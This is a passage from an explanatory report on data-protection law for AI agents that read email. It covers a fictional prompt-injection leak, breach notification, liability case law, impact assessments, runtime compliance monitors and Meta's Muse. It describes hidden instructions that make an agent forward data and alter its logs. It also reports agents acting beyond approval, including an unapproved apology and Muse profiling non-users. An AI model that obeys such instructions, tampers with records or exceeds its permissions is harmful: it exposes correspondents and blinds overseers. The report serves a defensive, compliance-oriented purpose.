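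She should preferably do so by phone. The EDPB warns against contacting people through a compromised channel, because attackers could use it to impersonate the controller. An email from the mailbox that has just leaked the carpenter's bank details could look like another fraud attempt.

A controller that fails to make a required notification can face a lower-tier fine. Poor security is a separate infringement, so a regulator can penalise both.

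### Anna's first 72 hours

The following timeline is invented. It assumes that Anna is a freelancer whose agent keeps complete transcripts.

| Time | What happens | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:40 | The agent follows a hidden instruction and forwards three messages to a stranger. | A breach has occurred, but Anna is not aware of it. |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The carpenter calls about a fake payment request that quotes a real invoice. | Anna has a suspicion and must investigate promptly. |
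| 09:10 | Anna stops the agent, cuts off its access to the mailbox and copies its transcripts. | She is containing the breach. The 72 hours have not begun. |
| 11:00 | She finds the forwarded messages in a transcript. | She is aware. The 72 hours end on Friday at 11:00. |
| 11:10 | She phones the carpenter, who alerts the bank. | This meets the Article 34 duty if she gives the required information. |
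| 12:00 | She sees that one forwarded message contains a payslip she prepared on another client's detailed instructions. | She is only a processor for the payslip. She tells that client, whose own 72 hours then begin. |
| 15:00 | She checks what else the agent opened or sent, and whether it saved the hostile instruction to memory. | She is establishing the extent of the breach and the risk. |
| Wednesday 11:00 | She sends the regulator a first notification with approximate numbers. | Details may follow in stages. |
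| Friday 11:00 | The deadline passes. | A first notification after this point must give reasons for the delay. |
| Following weeks | She sends the remaining details, restricts the agent and completes her record. | Article 33(5) requires the record even if the regulator takes no action. |

Anna's duties to the friend whose medical news was in the third message are less certain. The household exemption might still cover a private message, but it may not apply here because the agent searches the whole mailbox for her business. It would be safer for Anna to include the friend in the notification and phone them too, since the EDPB says controllers should consider damage likely when a breach involves health data.

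If Anna were an employee, her firm would be responsible for notifying. At 11:00 on Tuesday she would have to tell her employer about a leak from an agent she was not supposed to have, and she might be tempted to wait. Under the EDPB's guidelines, staff should report breaches upwards, but the guidelines do not specify when an employee's knowledge counts as the firm's. A regulator could argue that it counts immediately, because an employee acting within the firm is part of the controller. The firm could then miss the notification deadline before any manager had heard of the agent.

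### Without a reliable log

Anna went from suspicion to reasonable certainty in only two hours because she could read a transcript. Without one, she might search the sent-mail folder, but an agent that can send mail may also be able to delete the sent copy. It could also have sent the data in a web request, which leaves nothing in the mailbox. The carpenter's call would then be her only evidence, and a fraudster could instead have obtained the invoice from the carpenter's own computer.

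The missing log also makes it hard to tell how large the breach was. The agent had access to the whole mailbox, and Anna must decide how many of her 900 correspondents to warn. The EDPB gives the example of a web hosting company that finds a flaw that lets any user see any other user's account details. Without evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, although the flaw may still be a security infringement. By analogy, Anna does not have to warn 900 people merely because the agent could have forwarded their messages.

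This reasoning helps her only if she could have found evidence of further leaks. With complete transcripts, she can check that the agent opened 40 messages that night and sent three. If the agent kept no transcripts, the lack of evidence proves very little, and she would have to estimate the risk from what the agent could access. She might end up warning every correspondent, or posting a notice on her website that her AI agent may have leaked their data, which would probably cost an accountant more than storing the logs.

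A log on the same laptop may not be reliable either, because an agent that can write files and run commands may be able to alter it. A careful attacker could tell the agent to do so in the hidden instruction. Anna therefore needs a copy that the agent cannot change, for example on a separate system where it can add entries but not edit or delete them. Records at her mail provider and model provider can fill some gaps if she requests them before they expire.

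She should not rely on asking the agent what it did. The model would generate its answer from whatever notes and messages the controlling program gave it, so the answer could be plausible but wrong. It may help her decide where to look, but it does not show a regulator what left the mailbox.

### Leaks from a private mailbox

Articles 33 and 34 bind only controllers and processors, so none of these duties applies to Anna if the household exemption covers her, even if the leaked message is about a serious illness. Exempting private people from these duties made sense when they mostly leaked data one message at a time, but an agent can forward hundreds of messages in a few minutes.

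A company involved in the leak may still have duties. If the model provider suffers a breach affecting data for which it is a controller, it must notify the regulator and, if the risk is high, the people affected. If it only processes messages on Anna's behalf, Article 33(2) requires it to notify "the controller", but an exempt user is not a controller. The provider would presumably tell Anna anyway, but the GDPR would not require her to warn her friends.

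Official breach statistics therefore miss most leaks from agents used at home. Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the AP received 39,407 breach notifications in 2025. These notifications cover breaches of every kind, so they do not show how often agents used at work leak data either.

### Breaches in which the agent belongs to someone else

The same Dutch figures do show that attacks through email are growing. The AP counted 1,742 account takeovers in 2025, up from 607 in 2024. Phishing used to be mainly a consequence of data breaches, because criminals used leaked addresses, but it increasingly causes them. According to NL Times' *AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (2026), the AP warned in July that AI was increasing both dangers and urged organisations to improve their security immediately. An intruder can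 do more with an employee's account if it is connected to an agent, because the agent's permissions may extend beyond the mailbox.

On September 14, 2026, the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, announced the first breach notified to it in which an attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. Its post *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, by Francisco Pérez Bes, says that the agent used a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities, logged in, and then looked for flaws in the application on its own. The flaws it found let it modify personal data and access invoices. In the EDPB's terms, this was a breach of both integrity and confidentiality.

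Pérez Bes cautioned that the information came from the affected organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had yet to analyse. He added that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider's systems, or that the provider had designed the tool for malicious purposes. He also said that a single notification does not establish a trend, although he considered it a sign that such attacks are no longer theoretical.

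The case provides little evidence about how safe personal agents are, because this agent worked for the attacker. The affected organisation had the same duties as the victim of any other break-in. Vázquez Paredes (2026), in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado*, reports the AEPD's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, Pérez Bes wants organisations to cover AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, and to check whether procedures designed for manual attacks are fast enough. He also told them to pay more attention to digital identities and credentials, a category that includes an agent's access tokens.

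In June 2026, an agent from a large AI company, OpenAI, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

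The GDPR might not have prevented a similar delay in Europe. Article 33 would place the duty to notify on the portal's controller, whose 72 hours to do so would begin only when it became aware of the breach. The company whose agent got in would not be the portal's processor, so Article 33(2) would not require it to alert the controller. If the agent brought personal data back, the company could become a controller of that copy and would need a legal basis for keeping it, but that is a separate duty from warning the portal's controller. Australia's notification scheme also places the duty on the organisation that holds the data.

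### Who pays for the leak

Anna can face claims even if she notifies on time. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a GDPR infringement can seek compensation from the controller or processor. The carpenter would most likely rely on Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing.

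The leading judgment on hacked data is VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite (case C-340/21), which the CJEU decided in December 2023. In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had entered the national tax agency's systems and published data from them online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, VB, sought 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data or might blackmail, attack or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken security measures and that outsiders had caused the damage. The first court dismissed VB's claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

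The CJEU held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate. A national court must examine the actual measures and how well they matched the risks. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so VB did not have to show what was wrong with them. A controller also cannot avoid liability merely because a third party caused the damage.

The rule on proof helps the carpenter a great deal. Anna has to justify the agent's permissions and choice of model, which she knows and the carpenter does not. She would struggle to defend an agent that could read the whole mailbox and send messages without approval, because its developers' documentation warned about hidden instructions in email. Her case would be much stronger if she had restricted the agent to a few folders and required approval for every new recipient, and the attacker had bypassed both.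 A court could then find her security appropriate even though the attack succeeded.

A mistake by the agent would not automatically prove poor security either. In a German case that the CJEU decided in January 2024 (C-687/21), staff at an electronics shop handed a customer's purchase and credit documents, including income and bank details, to the wrong person. They recovered the documents within half an hour. The court held that the staff's mistake was not enough on its own to show inadequate security. Anna could make the same argument about an agent that picks the wrong client once. The argument would be less persuasive if the agent had made similar mistakes before and she kept using it with the same permissions.

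The claimant must also prove damage. The CJEU held in VB's case that fear of misuse alone can be enough, provided the national court finds the fear well founded in the circumstances. The carpenter's fear is clearly well founded, because someone who deliberately obtained the bank details has already tried to use them. If the fake payment request had worked, the carpenter could also claim the lost money. In the electronics shop case, by contrast, the CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk is not damage where it is established that the wrong recipient never learned what the documents contained.

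Without a reliable log, neither Anna nor her other correspondents can show whether the agent forwarded their messages. In June 2024 the CJEU considered a similar problem after a tax adviser's office had sent clients' post to an old address, and it was unclear whether the envelope that strangers opened had contained the tax return (C-590/22). The court held that fear of disclosure can justify compensation even if nobody can establish that the disclosure took place, but the claimant must prove the fear and its negative consequences. Anna could therefore face claims from people whose messages the agent never forwarded.

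Compensation is usually small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for a mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. A hundred such claims would total €10,000, which would hurt a freelance accountant, but few people would go to court for €100 alone. In England, *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) concerned pension statements posted to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that data protection claims don't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, but that any fear of misuse must be objectively well founded.

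If more than one controller or processor is responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) lets the claimant recover the full amount from any of them, and the one who pays can then recover the others' shares. The carpenter might prefer to sue the model provider, which has far more money than Anna. But a processor is liable only if it breached the GDPR's specific duties for processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The carpenter could argue that a model that follows a stranger's instructions is not secure. The provider would answer that it returned text to Anna's program as agreed, and that her program sent the email using permissions she had chosen. The provider probably has the better argument under current law, though the CJEU has not decided such a case.

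Claiming compensation from OpenClaw's developers under Article 82 would be even harder, because they are probably neither controllers nor processors of Anna's mail. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, would not help much, because it excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and, according to its recitals, an invasion of privacy does not by itself give rise to liability. Unless someone finds the attacker, the carpenter's most realistic claim is against Anna, whose insurance may or may not cover what her agent does.

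## A risk assessment for an agent that reads mail

A controller that has to prove in court that its security was appropriate needs a record of what it considered beforehand. For riskier processing, Article 35 of the GDPR requires such a record, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before the processing starts. Skipping it is an infringement even if no data leaks.

The duty applies when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. Article 35(3) lists three cases that always require a DPIA:

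- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of the sensitive data covered by Article 9, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

An agent that sorts mail and drafts replies comes closest to the second case, large-scale processing of sensitive data, because almost any mailbox contains health data. But the GDPR doesn't define "large scale", and the three cases are only examples of when an assessment is required.

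In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, issued more practical guidelines, usually cited as WP 248. They list nine criteria, and as a rule of thumb, processing that meets two needs a DPIA. Meeting one can be enough, and a controller whose processing meets two may still conclude that the risk is not high if it documents its reasons.

Each regulator must also publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that does not. The Dutch list includes systematic monitoring of employees, for example of their email. The British regulator requires a DPIA for innovative technology, including AI, if the processing meets any of the other European criteria. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the EU's national lists with common ones.

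The AEPD considers agents "undoubtedly a new technology", but does not conclude that every use needs a DPIA. An organisation may need one for some of an agent's tasks and not for others. An organisation that already has a DPIA for a task should review it before handing the task to an agent.

### The nine criteria and a firm of 40

Suppose Anna's employer, the fictional accounting firm, has 40 staff and wants to replace her unapproved agent with an official one. The new agent would read all 40 mailboxes, which hold 500,000 messages from 15,000 people.

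| Criterion in WP 248 | The firm's agent | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | It sorts messages, not people. Ranking clients by how late they pay would change this. | No |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | Employees make all decisions about clients. | No |
| Systematic monitoring | It reads all incoming mail and logs its work for each employee, although the firm does not intend to observe anyone. | Arguable |
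| Sensitive or highly personal data | Payslips can reveal sick leave, and WP 248 gives emails as an example of highly personal data. | Yes |
| Large scale | 15,000 correspondents is a lot for a small firm, but there is no fixed threshold. | Arguable |
| Matching or combining datasets | It can combine messages that different clients sent for different reasons. | Arguable |
| Vulnerable people | WP 248 includes employees, who cannot easily refuse their employer. | Yes |
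| Innovative technology | It is a language-model agent. | Yes |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | It turns nobody away. Filtering out enquiries from new clients would change this. | No |

The agent clearly meets three criteria, so the firm needs a DPIA however it resolves the arguable ones.

The answer is less obvious when Anna is a freelancer. Under recital 91, a doctor or lawyer who practises alone does not process patients' or clients' data on a large scale, so a DPIA should not be mandatory. The same reasoning fits an accountant, but the recital deals only with scale, and an agent that reads Anna's whole mailbox still involves highly personal data and innovative technology. Spain's list of exempt processing also covers self-employed professionals who work alone, but not if they clearly meet two or more of the Spanish criteria.

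Anna would therefore probably need a DPIA for an agent with access to the whole mailbox. If it could open only a folder of suppliers' invoices, she probably would not need one, and a short note of her reasons would be enough. For payroll work where she is only a processor, her client is responsible for any DPIA, and she has to help.

### Drafting the assessment

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to describe the processing and its purposes, assess its necessity, its proportionality and the risks to the people whose data is processed, and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected. The firm can easily ask its staff, and it could ask a few clients how they feel about software reading their messages.

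A template can save work. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), written for public-sector customers of its Copilot assistant, broadly follows the Irish regulator's sample. But a vendor cannot know that the firm's payroll team receives sick notes by email, so the firm has to describe its own mail. The first half of its invented DPIA might read:

- Purposes: The agent sorts incoming mail by client and deadline, finds documents on request and drafts replies. The firm does not use it to assess staff or look for new business.
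- Data flows: The agent fetches messages from the mail server and sends the text it needs to a model provider, which is the firm's processor. It saves drafts in the mailbox, notes in a separate memory and a record of each step in a log. It may also consult the tax authority's public website and a currency service.
- People: The data concerns 40 employees, 15,000 correspondents and an unknown number of people whom the correspondents mention.
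- Necessity: The firm has a legitimate interest in answering clients faster. The agent needs this year's client mail for that, but not the archive or any messages to the personnel department or the company doctor.

The AEPD recommends applying data minimisation to each operation as well as to the task as a whole. For example, an agent needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check its spelling, and it can send the reply without analysing the content.

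This draft is weakest on sensitive data. Legitimate interests can cover ordinary client mail, but not a diagnosis that a client mentions to explain a late tax return, which needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. The firm can exclude some folders and filter the rest. The AEPD suggests that a small language model could check data as it passes between the agent's steps. But such a filter has to read a diagnosis to remove it, and it will miss some diagnoses. More security doesn't solve this problem, because the firm may not be allowed to process the data at all.

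### The rule of 2 and the Spanish guide's other measures

For the second half of the DPIA, the firm can use the AEPD's February guide. Its section on risk management includes a minimum standard called the "rule of 2", which comes from browser security and which several authors have adapted to agents. Under this rule, an agent should never combine all three of the following without safeguards: processing input that nobody has checked, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. Each permitted pair comes with a condition:

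- An agent that reads unchecked input and sensitive information may not act without human supervision.
- An agent that has sensitive information and acts automatically may process only input whose integrity and security are guaranteed.
- An agent that reads unchecked input and acts automatically may not have access to sensitive information or personal data.

An agent that answers email automatically combines all three and breaks the rule. The AEPD also advises private users against such agents. The firm's mail comes from outsiders and is full of personal data, so only the first pair is realistic, and an employee has to approve what the agent does.

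However, approving each outgoing email is not enough. The AEPD also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions, along with copying sensitive information elsewhere in the organisation. An agent that saves notes unasked, as OpenClaw does, can therefore break the rule even if an employee checks every email. Web searches need limits too, because the search terms can carry personal data out of the firm.

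The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point that concerns only cybersecurity. The rule does not address inaccurate data or a provider receiving more data than it needs. The guide's other measures cover a wider range of risks.

Separate memories reduce the risk that one client's data will appear in a reply to another. In the AEPD's example, a customer-service agent keeps every case in one shared memory, and a customer uses carefully worded prompts to extract information about other people. The firm could keep one memory per client and switch memory off for payroll, so that a hidden instruction in a payroll email could not carry over into the next task.

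A whitelist keeps personal data away from recipients that the firm has not vetted. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records each approved service, its version and how far the organisation trusts it. The whitelist also stops calls to any services that a language model invents.

Confirmation steps reduce the risk of misdirected or hijacked messages. The AEPD recommends them for irreversible actions, such as sending or deleting, and whenever the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its task. They depend on people paying attention. If each of the firm's 40 employees approves 30 drafts a day, many of those 1,200 approvals will get only a glance. The AEPD expects reviewers to have the authority, training, information and time to overrule the agent, and wants organisations to audit regularly whether the supervision works.

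Making the agent's changes and deletions reversible limits the damage from mistakes. For example, the firm can keep deleted messages for 30 days. But it cannot retrieve an email from a stranger's inbox, so for outgoing mail it has to rely on confirmation before sending.

Step limits reduce the size of a leak. The AEPD suggests hard limits on the number of steps and "circuit breakers" that stop the agent if it gets stuck in a loop, opens data in bulk or tries to send out large amounts. If the firm caps each task at 50 messages, one hijacked task can expose at most 50 of the 500,000.

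Logs help the firm establish whose data leaked. They can also become a detailed profile of each employee's work, so the AEPD recommends recording only what is essential, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. If one language model serves several tasks, it should not store the text of the requests it receives. Each task then keeps its own log, so no single log contains everyone's data.

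### The remaining risk and the duty to consult

The firm can now complete its invented DPIA. The ratings are judgments, and another assessor might reasonably choose different ones.

| Risk to correspondents | Before | Measures | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction sends their data to a stranger | High | Confirmation before sending, whitelist, step limit | Medium, because a hurried employee may approve a harmful draft |
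| Their data appears in a reply to another client | High | Separate memories, confirmation before sending | Low |
| The model provider receives sensitive data it doesn't need | High | Excluded folders, filter, contract that rules out storage and training | Medium, because the filter misses some |
| The agent saves something false about them | Medium | Employee approval of new notes, expiry dates | Low |
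| The agent deletes or changes their documents | Medium | 30 days to undo | Low |
| The firm cannot tell whose data leaked | High | Logs that the agent cannot change | Low |

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures". Read literally, that could cover every project that needs a DPIA. Under Recital 84 and WP 248, however, the controller must consult only if the risk remains high after all reasonable measures. WP 248 gives the example of serious consequences that people might not overcome, such as losing their job or getting into financial jeopardy.

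On these ratings, the firm does not have to consult the regulator. It would have to if it wanted the agent to answer clients overnight without approval, because the first risk would stay high. A leak of bank details could put a client in financial jeopardy. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend this by six. It gives written advice if it thinks the plan would infringe the GDPR, and it can also prohibit the processing. Most small firms would probably give up the overnight replies rather than consult.

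### SURF's assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Much larger organisations have published DPIAs of a comparable product. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft 365 Copilot. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) covers the paid education licence, which gives the assistant access to internal documents and mail.

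The first version of the risk assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot is dated December 17, 2024. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, it had 213 pages and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* describes three of the main concerns. It was unclear what data Microsoft collected about people's use of Copilot, and its answers to people who requested their data were incomplete and incomprehensible. Copilot was also likely to generate false personal data that users would not notice because they relied on it too much. The fourth high risk was how long Microsoft kept metadata about use of the service. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

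SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025), from the office that manages the Dutch government's major software suppliers, likewise concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from the Dutch municipalities' information security service, limited its warning to the processing of personal data, noting that tasks such as drafting a text about a local event involve little or no risk.

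Microsoft then made changes, and on September 11, 2025, SURF announced that two of the four high risks were now medium (PPC Land, *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, 2025). Privacy Company counted two medium and nine low risks in total, so the other two high risks had apparently become low. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month retention of pseudonymised metadata. SURF now advised restraint instead of avoidance. The low ratings held only if institutions took the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to the search engine Bing.

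Kimmijser (2026) reports for Microsoft, in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. Microsoft maintains that Copilot can meet the GDPR's accuracy principle because it supports users rather than deciding for them, and that its retention period is lawful. Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that the University of Twente was preparing a pilot for 250 employees in September. The university's chief information security officer argued that providing AI safely was better than holding it back.

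The DPIA was useful partly as a bargaining tool, because its negative advice gave Microsoft a reason to change its product. A firm of 40 people has no such influence. It can read the published results, but it can't simply adopt them. According to de Ranitz in *Microsoft Update*, the DPIA was meant to help SURF and SLM procure technology, and Privacy Company leaves each institution to decide which tasks are suitable for Copilot. The four high risks were about the data Microsoft collects and the text Copilot generates. An agent that sends messages adds risks that the firm has to assess itself.

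### Assessing steps that are unknown in advance

Even with a DPIA that describes what the agent may do, the firm cannot know how it will act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see this as a basic problem. They argue that DPIAs in practice assume a fairly stable set of operations, which an organisation can assess beforehand and reassess after clearly identifiable changes, but that it is hard to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process or for what purposes. They mention a startup's agent that in 2025 disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, and then sent an apology without approval. A careful DPIA might have anticipated the disclosure, but probably not the unapproved apology.

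Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the same information can be appropriate to share in one context and not in another. An agent that books a medical appointment may have to share the patient's medical history, but should not share the patient's finances. A list of permitted data does not capture this distinction. The accounting firm's agent may be allowed to use a client's income both to write a letter to the tax office and to reply to the client's business partner, but it should include the figure only in the letter.

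Dutch experience partly supports the criticism. Alongside the DPIA, SLM began to assess Copilot with a Dutch method for examining how an algorithm affects fundamental rights. SLM found the method less suitable for a general-purpose system and paused the work while it looked for other methods and guidance. But the DPIA of the same product went ahead and led to concrete changes, so assessing a general-purpose assistant in advance can evidently be useful.

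One reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that a DPIA can set limits without predicting each step. If ordinary software enforces those limits, and not just an instruction to the model, the firm's agent cannot open an excluded folder or send an email without approval, whatever it decides to do. This answers the criticism fairly well for unknown recipients and large leaks, but less well for information that is appropriate in one reply and not in another, because no fixed permission separates the two.

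Under Article 35(11) of the GDPR, the controller must also, where necessary, review whether the processing still matches the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. For an agent, a new model, a new skill or a new type of mistake could change the risk. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page DPIA of Copilot by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, reached its second version less than three months after its first.

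The AEPD suggests ways to keep an assessment current. An organisation can start with low-risk tasks, let the agent observe how people work before it adapts its responses, and control when updates take effect. It can also keep a fixed set of test cases with known correct results and repeat them after every change. For example, it might check that the agent still refuses to forward a payslip in a test email.

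Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge the duty to review, but think it works best if organisations use DPIAs as adaptive tools rather than paperwork to complete before launch. Review is also difficult in practice, because a provider may change its model without telling the organisation, and an agent with a memory can behave differently from one week to the next without any update. The AEPD concludes that the more an organisation automates its processing, the more it has to automate the supervision.

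### Checking compliance while the agent runs

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built and tested a program that does part of this. Their monitor, C-Trace, sits between an agent and its tools. It records each message, tool call, consent and erasure request, and labels it with the types of personal data it contains and, where relevant, the purpose it serves. It then applies four rules:

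- If a purpose requires consent, the person must already have given it.
- The purpose must be on a list that the organisation has declared.
- A tool call may contain only the types of data that its purpose needs.
- After an erasure request, the agent may not disclose that person's data again.

If a step breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it or removes the excess data. Because it keeps a record of earlier steps, it can catch violations that no single message reveals. In one example, a customer claims to have agreed to marketing the day before. The monitor ignores the claim because only the application's own consent system can record consent.

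Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor in four settings: an online shop, an airline, a medical records service and a bank that checks new customers' identities. In all four, the agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and they configured it not to refuse requests. Each setting had 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each rule. A program generated half of them, and the other half began with prompts from published collections of attacks. The researchers also included harmless dialogues to see whether the monitor blocked too much.

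Without a monitor, 1,033 of the 1,600 attacks succeeded. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in single messages, prevented much of the excessive data collection but almost none of the consent violations. With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every attack and blocked no harmless dialogues. This result mainly confirms that the rules work as written, and Kahani and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee the same performance in real use.

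They learned more by introducing errors into the labels. In one test they randomly removed labels, so the monitor overlooked some personal data. In another they added false labels.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded without a monitor | Violations missed with 10% of labels removed (worst rule) | Harmless traffic blocked with 10% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 75% | 5% | 16% |
| Airline | 60% | 7% | 8% |
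| Medical records | 62% | 12% | 2% |
| Bank | 62% | 10% | 0% |

With a labelling error rate of 50 percent, the monitor missed up to 60 percent of rule violations and blocked up to 54 percent of harmless traffic. The weak point is therefore the labels, which Kahani and colleagues produced with a simple pattern-matching program. Labelling an order form is much easier than recognising that "I won't be in on Thursday, the scan is at ten" is about someone's health. The researchers recommend blocking a step when the label is in doubt, but in a mailbox this could interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

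The tests also differ from the firm's situation because the attacks came from the person talking to the agent, while a mail agent must also handle instructions hidden in other people's messages. The rule on consent would be of little use to a firm that relies on legitimate interests. The success rates apply to one small model, and a different model might attempt far fewer or far more violations. What counts as a violation is also partly a matter of interpretation. When Kahani and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of violations against the text of the GDPR, its verdicts matched their own test in 88 percent of cases overall, but in only 71 percent of those about consent.

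Kahani and colleagues don't cover DPIAs, but their monitor relies on much of the same information. Someone has to list the agent's purposes, the data each purpose requires and the tools that serve it. The firm works these out in the first half of its DPIA. If it wrongly decides that drafting replies requires payslips, the monitor will let the payslips through every time.

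## Agents hosted by large companies and the Irish regulator

The fictional accounting firm can list its agent's purposes and tools because it sets up the agent itself. With a hosted agent, the provider has already designed the memory and default settings before the user signs up. Several large companies launched such agents in 2026, and many of these companies answer to the Irish data protection regulator.

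Meta's Muse is the best documented agent hosted by a large company. Meta released it to adults in the United States on September 8, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta announced the EU launch on December 7 in *Meet Muse* (2026). Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud. It can read mail, book travel and fill in forms, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, that checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email.

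In July, OpenAI also launched an agent, ChatGPT Work, which gathers context from a user's apps and files, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026). ChatGPT can also search and read iCloud Mail, send email and look up contacts, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *release notes* described agents called "dots" that can pay from a wallet without seeing the user's card number. Muse likewise cannot see its user's passwords. Hiding these details protects the user, but it does not limit what an agent may record about the user's friends.

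### What Muse records about other people

Meta's launch text gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser, and found that its notes go much further. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and about people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

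A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings and told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". This wording overstates how much users choose when they connect a mailbox, since that one decision gives the agent access to years of messages that other people wrote.

Some of what Muse learns also leaves the virtual machine. Each agent has instructions to remove names and other identifying details from its observations and share the rest as lessons, which Meta uses to improve the product. If this makes the lessons anonymous, they are not personal data and the GDPR does not cover them. A lesson that still points to a particular person remains personal data, and an agent removing details automatically will probably miss some.

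TIME examined Muse when it was available only in the United States, so the European version may keep different notes. SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta vice president acknowledged the company can technically look inside users' machines, although its policies forbid it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says Meta aimed to release a confidential version, whose contents it could not see, before the end of the year.

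### Why Ireland leads

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, one lead authority handles a company's cross-border processing in the EU, so the company does not have to deal with a regulator in every member state. The lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment, which is usually its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company processes data, that office is the main establishment.

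Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) is their lead data protection regulator in the EU. It has supervised AI at companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Under this system, which lawyers call the one-stop shop, the lead authority does not decide alone. A friend of a Muse user in Madrid can complain to the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, which passes a cross-border case to the DPC. After investigating, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object, and if the DPC does not accept a serious objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases, another authority can order temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months.

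Such cases can take years. An EU regulation adopted in 2025 will set deadlines for them from April 2027. For new products, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) relies heavily on a quicker method that it calls supervision. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes supervision as voluntary and separate from complaints and formal inquiries. A company shows the DPC its plans and risk assessments, ideally before it processes any data, and the DPC tries to influence the design.

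Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, including agents. Most of these engagements ended with recommendations. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72 percent of the supervision function's decisions involved transparency. The DPC says supervision has also improved companies' legal bases, data minimisation and protection of children. Outsiders can rarely check this self-assessment because the companies' plans are confidential.

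The UK left the one-stop shop when it left the EU, so the ICO deals with Meta directly. In *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (November 24, 2026), ICO chief executive Paul Arnold said the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The wider public includes people who write to Muse users, but Arnold did not explain how they could control this use.

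### The Irish statement of December 4

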